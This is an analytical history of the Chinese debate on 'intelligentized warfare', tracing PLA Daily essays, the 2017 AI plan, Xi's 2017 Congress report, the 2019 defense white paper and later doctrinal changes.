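On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's premier center of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth one trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. Defense was a small part of a mainly civilian document. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, defense equipment and what Kania translates as "military deduction", which seems to cover planning, war games and simulation. It also told research institutes, universities, companies and the defense industry to set up regular channels for working together. The plan gave military AI the support of a national program but left the question of a new form of war to the CMC.

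Xi opened the 19th Party Congress on 18 October with a report that set the Party's line for the next five years. Its defense section called on the PLA to speed up the development of military intelligentization (*jiakuai junshi zhinenghua fazhan*). A leader's words to a Party Congress carry more authority than any white paper. In the NIDS commentary *中国共産党第 19 回全国代表大会の基礎的分析*, Yamaguchi (山口, 2017) points out that the report gave Xi's ideas on the military the status of "thought", an important term in the Party, and made them the guide for building the armed forces. One of the four pillars of that thought is strengthening the military through science and technology.

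Xi's wording was modest enough that both Yang Xueshan and Liu could have accepted it. He spoke of intelligentization as something for the PLA to develop and did not use the term "intelligentized warfare". In the next clause, he called for better joint operations based on networked information systems, which is the language of informatization. His dated targets also belonged to the older programs. *Strong PLA to better protect global peace* (Wang, 2017) quotes his goals for 2020, which were to basically achieve mechanization and to make considerable progress in applying information technology. In the official English text, China Daily's *Staying committed to the Chinese path of building strong armed forces* (2017), Xi also tells the PLA to "adapt military strategy to new conditions", which leaves room for new guidelines without announcing any.

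### Did Liu shape the wording?

Liu had the rank and office to influence the report, and he had made the case publicly seven months before Xi spoke. One of his themes, human-machine hybrid intelligence, is also among the research priorities in the July plan. However, civilian AI scientists used the same term, so the drafters need not have taken it from Liu.

Others had already said most of what Liu said in March. Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya had written about command in an approaching "era of intelligentization" in *China Military Science* in July 2016, and the image of the bend had appeared in a PLA Daily headline the month before. Xi had stressed the importance of AI and robotics to China's economy in June 2014. On 23 February 2017, twelve days before Liu's remarks appeared, Kania (2017), drawing on published Chinese sources in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications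 of Artificial Intelligence*, told a US congressional commission that the PLA was on a path toward "intelligentized" warfare.

Other senior officers were raising similar ideas. Four days before Liu's remarks, Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, an army commander, had recommended using big data to make command more scientific. In June, He Lei, a vice president of the Academy of Military Science, wrote in the newspaper *Study Times* about seizing the initiative in future warfare. Liu may stand out in English-language accounts partly because Kania quotes him at the start of a chapter.

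Liu made his October remarks after Xi had delivered his report, so they cannot have influenced it. If anything, the report influenced them. The headline over Liu's remarks repeats Xi's phrase *junshi zhinenghua fazhan* exactly, and "strategic opportunity" echoes the July plan. By then Liu was explaining an official line, to which he added his own image of the bend.

Liu most likely voiced a view that was already forming and, because of his post, made it more respectable. His private influence could have been much larger. The Party drafts its Congress reports behind closed doors over many months and has not published the drafts or the papers that the CMC's departments submitted. The clause on intelligentization may have come from Liu's commission, the Academy of Military Science or the civilian officials behind the AI plan, and Liu would have had reason to praise it on television in any of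 these cases.

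## 2018 to July 2019: rival definitions and the defense white paper

After the Party Congress, contributors to PLA Daily could assume that the army would develop "military intelligentization", but they still had to define the kind of war it was for. Iida found no writer who expected AI to have only a minor effect on war. The writers disagreed about whether intelligentized warfare was a late stage of informatized warfare or a replacement for it.

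### Highest stage or new form

On 9 March 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College published "The Curtain on Intelligentized Warfare Gradually Raised". In Iida's summary, they recalled that intelligentized warfare had once counted as a subtype of informatized warfare, alongside digital and networked warfare. Digital warfare centers on controlling individual circuits, and networked warfare on systems of networks. Intelligentized warfare centers on "collaborative intelligence" (*xietong zhineng*) between people and machines, and the side with more of it decides and acts better. These three types closely resemble the three stages Wang Kebin set out in 2015.

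Ren and Jing called intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare", but added that it had "sublated" informatized warfare. The term, which Marxism took from Hegel, means to overcome something while preserving what was valuable in it. Their definition therefore leaves more room for a real break between the two than "highest form" suggests.

On 26 July 2018 Li Shijiang, Yang Ziming and Chen Fenyou of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College defined intelligentized warfare, in Iida's account, as war that depends mainly on AI. The definition does not mention information or networks. They gave AI the role that gunpowder and the steam engine had in earlier changes, and described the result as "another major military revolution". Eastwood's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (Jamestown Foundation, 2019) quotes a PLA Daily article of the same date, almost certainly theirs,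 that predicted "entirely new models of command and control".

Li Minghai, who matched each age of production with its own form of war, also expected a new form. But his PLA Daily essay of 6 November 2018, as cited in Yatsuzuka's NIDS commentary, defines intelligentized warfare first as "integrated warfare based on IoT (Internet of Things) systems", meaning networks of connected devices. The definition adds that forces use intelligent weapons on these networks in every domain from land to cyberspace. Without the word "intelligent", it would describe informatized war fairly well.

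Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering tried to reconcile the two views in *China Youth Daily* in April 2019. Li reasoned that intelligentized warfare must be informatized warfare at a higher level, because AI is a kind of information technology. But Li thought it might still change war as much as mechanization or nuclear weapons had, depending on how far AI developed. Iida thinks different expectations about AI's development explain much of the wider disagreement. In Iida's account, writers who expected AI to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon foresaw a new form of war, while those who expected it to remain an aid foresaw continuity.

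Five weeks before the white paper, Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi gave a cautious answer in the PLA Daily essay on war design. They judged that war was moving toward an "advanced stage" of informatized war, with intelligent features becoming more evident. The same writers had set the three-part test for a new form of war.

### Upgrading the forces or rebuilding them

If intelligentized warfare is the last stage of informatization, the PLA can add AI to the ships, aircraft and command networks it already has and keep its current strategic guidelines. Ren and Jing favored this approach and wanted mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to develop together, with AI speeding up the other two. If intelligentized warfare is a new form of warfare, the PLA also has to change its units and methods, and forces built around older weapons lose much of their purpose.

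Chai Shan's essay on drone swarms, published on 16 July 2019, shows what rebuilding might involve. In Iida's summary, a swarm costs less than the air-to-ground missiles it replaces, can complete its mission after losing some members, and is spread out, which makes it hard to destroy and helps it get through defenses. An army persuaded by this argument would buy many cheap machines instead of a few expensive ones, and would need new units to operate them. On 11 July, Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao had predicted in the same newspaper that unmanned forces would do most of the fighting, as partners of human soldiers and no longer as their servants.

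The services had different interests in the outcome. Huang estimates that the ground forces had the most to lose from unmanned warfare, and that the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA set up at the end of 2015 for space, cyber and electronic warfare, had the most to gain. These estimates come from scoring published articles and statements, so they are only a rough guide to what the services wanted. Ren and Jing's preference for continuity fits their post at an infantry college, but two authors are weak evidence of what the ground forces wanted.

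On the same newspaper page as the war-design essay, Yang Yaohui proposed a major reorganization without announcing a new form of war. The first rule of Yang's "new operational system" was to make the most effective use of information, which is a principle of informatized war. But Yang also wanted to replace fixed chains of command with groups that form over the network as needed. Yang argued that it was impossible to give every weapon human-level intelligence because computers could simulate only about 25,000 human neurons, against 100 billion in an adult brain. Yang thought it better to link many simple machines that follow a few simple rules, as birds in a flock do. The neuron count is a poor measure of what AI can do, since AlphaGo won without simulating a brain, but the case for simple rules does not depend on it.

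In a third essay on the page, Hu Jian, who had long worked on military exercises, warned theorists that some new operational theories failed on the training ground. Many came from foreign armies and suited those armies' equipment and organization. Hu pointed out that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war and was still moving from mechanization to informatization.

Hu's example was a brigade exercise in which soldiers on the "blue" side said they could win even if the enemy destroyed their command post, because battalions and smaller units coordinated among themselves. An attack on key points that would paralyze a large force might therefore fail against a small one. Hu was not writing about AI, but his objection applies to any plan to rebuild an army around a form of war that nobody has yet fought.

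### Which decisions machines may make

On 17 October 2018 Lu Zhisheng took up cooperation between people and machines in PLA Daily, and essays published between January and April 2019 went further into how the two should divide command. Li Minghai's essay of 15 January 2019, on how such wars are won, distinguished three kinds of "intelligentized decision". Iida describes them in order of how much they leave to machines:

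- In human-machine decisions, people make the high-level choices that call for creativity, and computers process the data.
- In "cloud brain" decisions, a shared network gathers information from scattered units and supports their command. It can reconfigure itself after a cyberattack.
- In "neural network" decisions, a future AI makes even strategic choices without any human involvement.

Li also expected a contest of algorithms, in which the side with the better ones would predict the course of a battle and be "winning before the war". Li thought quantum computers would help by quickly producing new plans as the enemy's situation changed. Eastwood noted that Li offered no concrete steps toward the cloud brain's neural network. A deeper problem with prediction is that the enemy also has algorithms and will try to mislead its opponent's. Quantum computers are faster only at certain kinds of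 problem, and nobody has shown that predicting an opponent's plan is one of them.

Three researchers at the Academy of Military Science gave a more practical answer on 18 April 2019. Iida's English paper calls the lead author Yuan Yun, but this is probably Yuan Yi, who had asked in January 2017 whether AI would command future wars. The Japanese form of the character for *Yi* is 芸, which is read *yun* in Chinese, so this may be a translation error.

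Iida reports that Yuan and co-authors Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun divided authority by level of command. At the tactical level, they wanted machines to command air defense, missile defense and network defense, where people react too slowly. Humans would keep direct command even there if an action was politically sensitive, had a special objective or took place in a complex environment. At the campaign level, commanders could give machines part of the work of planning operations, assigning tasks, choosing targets and allocating resources. At the strategic level, humans would keep control of personnel, of when to start and end combat, and of weapons capable of mass casualties. They would keep the final decision however quickly AI improved.

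This is the most useful of the proposals because it addresses which decisions need speed. Its weakness is that the levels overlap in practice. An air-defense system that shoots down an aircraft during a crisis makes a tactical decision that could start a war. The exception for politically sensitive cases nominally covers this, but somebody has to recognize the case as sensitive before the machine fires, and the machine is used because people are too slow.

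Yuan's two essays also fit Iida's explanation of the wider dispute. In April Yuan expected AI to remain an assistant at the highest level, and in June Yuan and two other co-authors considered intelligentized warfare only an advanced stage of informatized war. Li Minghai, who imagined machines making strategy on their own, expected a new form of war.

Others gave human commanders a larger role. On 30 April Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces argued in PLA Daily that machines could not surpass human creativity, and that people would remain at the center of the OODA loop. Officers responsible for operations also joined the discussion. Wang Peng, a deputy chief of staff in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, wrote in the journal *National Defense Technology* in February 2019. Yatsuzuka's NIDS commentary reports that Wang considered "control of intelligence" the strategic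 core of the new warfare, linked to control of the sea and the air. To win it, the PLA would need AI in its operations and training as well as its weapons.

### The white paper of July 2019

By October 2018 the subject had reached China's military diplomacy. That month the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a defense conference with more than 500 participants from 67 countries, put "artificial intelligence and the evolution of the form of war" on its agenda for the first time, Yang Tiehu (2018) reported in *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式* for the news site Huanqiu.

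The State Council Information Office published *China's National Defense in the New Era* on 24 July 2019. In the previous defense white paper, from 2015, the form of war was "accelerating its evolution to informationization". In the official English version of the 2019 paper, war "is evolving in form towards informationized warfare", while "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *China's National Defense in the New Era* thus keeps informatized warfare as the form towards which war is evolving and adds intelligentized warfare in a separate clause.

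The official English also loses something from the Chinese. In the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* (2019), Kania translates the first clause as war "accelerating in its evolution", so the official translators dropped the acceleration that their predecessors had kept in 2015. The second clause ends with *chuxian duanni*, roughly "the first signs appear", which implies that the new kind of war has in some sense begun. An English reader, told that it is "on the horizon", would think it further off than a Chinese reader would.

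Neither version gives a date or tells the PLA to do anything. Huang argues that in strategic documents the crucial decision is usually how to word a concept, and that *chuxian duanni* allowed the drafters to recognize intelligentized warfare while playing down its urgency. The surrounding text supports this reading, since it lists AI beside quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things, and describes the new military technologies as "based on IT". Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* (2020) points out that the white paper's official position was still that the PLA had not finished mechanizing.

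### The guidelines behind it

The military strategic guidelines rank above a white paper, and they changed less. In January 2019 Xi told an expanded meeting of the CMC to "thoroughly implement" the "military strategic guideline for the new era". Wuthnow and Fravel (2022) conclude in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'* that the CMC adopted a new strategy that year, but one largely consistent with the old. The PLA was still to prepare for "informatized local wars", and its basic form of operations was still "integrated joint operations", in which the services fight as one connected force. The changes were mostly political. "New era", Xi's own slogan, replaced "new situation" in the title, and the strategy reflected Xi's stronger position, a new command structure and growing threats from the United States and Taiwan.

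Yatsuzuka had read the new title differently in the NIDS commentary, completed less than a month after the white paper. Yatsuzuka wrote that the guideline seemed to be a strategy designed with intelligentized warfare in mind, and that the phrase in the white paper showed the PLA had reached some consensus on preparing for it.

Wuthnow and Fravel have better evidence than Yatsuzuka, who relied mainly on the title and its timing. They could also use later PLA textbooks and explanations by Chinese officers, including one from the CMC's Joint Staff Department. Their conclusion is still an inference about an unpublished document, and white papers can reveal such decisions years late. The CMC adopted integrated joint operations as the basic form in 2004, for example, but it was confirmed only in the 2010 white paper. However, Wuthnow and Fravel found no authoritative statement through 2021 that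 another formula had replaced "informatized local wars".

### He Lei's essay

On 8 August 2019, fifteen days after the white paper, PLA Daily published "Intelligentized Wars Are Not Far Off" by Lieutenant General He Lei, who was a vice president of the Academy of Military Science in 2017. It is the newspaper's earliest known essay on the subject after the white paper. He Lei counted intelligentized war as the fifth form of war, siding with those who saw it as a new form. Huang treats the essay as the leading example of writing driven by technology and a sense of urgency, in contrast to National Defense University commentators who stressed that human commanders were irreplaceable.

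He's headline gives a rough date, which the white paper did not. Because of He's rank, readers could easily mistake the essay for official guidance, but it was a signed essay and did not end the argument. On 14 November, Wu Minwen published another signed essay in PLA Daily, headlined "Intelligentization Is the Advanced Stage of Informatization".

### Counting the articles

Huang charts how many PLA Daily articles mentioned each kind of war from 2010 to 2024. The figures up to 2021 draw on *Unmasking the Devil in the Chinese Details*, a 2022 study by Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee, and Huang added the later years. The line for intelligentized war eventually crosses the line for informatized war. Huang reads this as a shift in attention and warns against taking it for a change of strategy.

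Even the shift in attention is uncertain, because Huang's looser search for intelligentized war also picks up articles about smart weapons, while the exact-phrase search for informatized war misses relevant articles. For example, it misses the official formula in the guidelines, "informatized local wars" (*xinxihua jubu zhanzheng*), because "local" (*jubu*) comes between "informatized" and "wars".

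Both errors favor intelligentized war and probably make the lines cross too early. Huang estimates that duplicates inflate the database by 3 to 5 percent and that it misses about 2 percent of articles, but these duplicates and omissions probably matter little compared with the difference in search terms. A fair comparison would use an exact phrase for both and include "informatized local wars".

### After 2019

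Official policy changed first on how to build the army. In July 2020 Xi added intelligentization to the guidelines for developing the PLA, and that November the Party called for the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, as Pekingnology recounts. Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the CMC, explained that mechanization was the base, informatization the lead and intelligentization the direction, and on the same day the defense ministry declared mechanization basically complete. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* gave the subject much more space, and Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* (Jamestown Foundation, 2021) quotes its references to "informationized and intelligentized" wars. In December 2024 Chai and Hsieh still described a change in the strategic guidelines, from winning informatized wars to winning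 intelligentized ones, as something the PLA might do, and Huang saw no substantive move in that direction by 2026. PLA Daily has kept using the two terms together, as in an article on how to win "informationized and intelligentized warfare" summarized in Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*.
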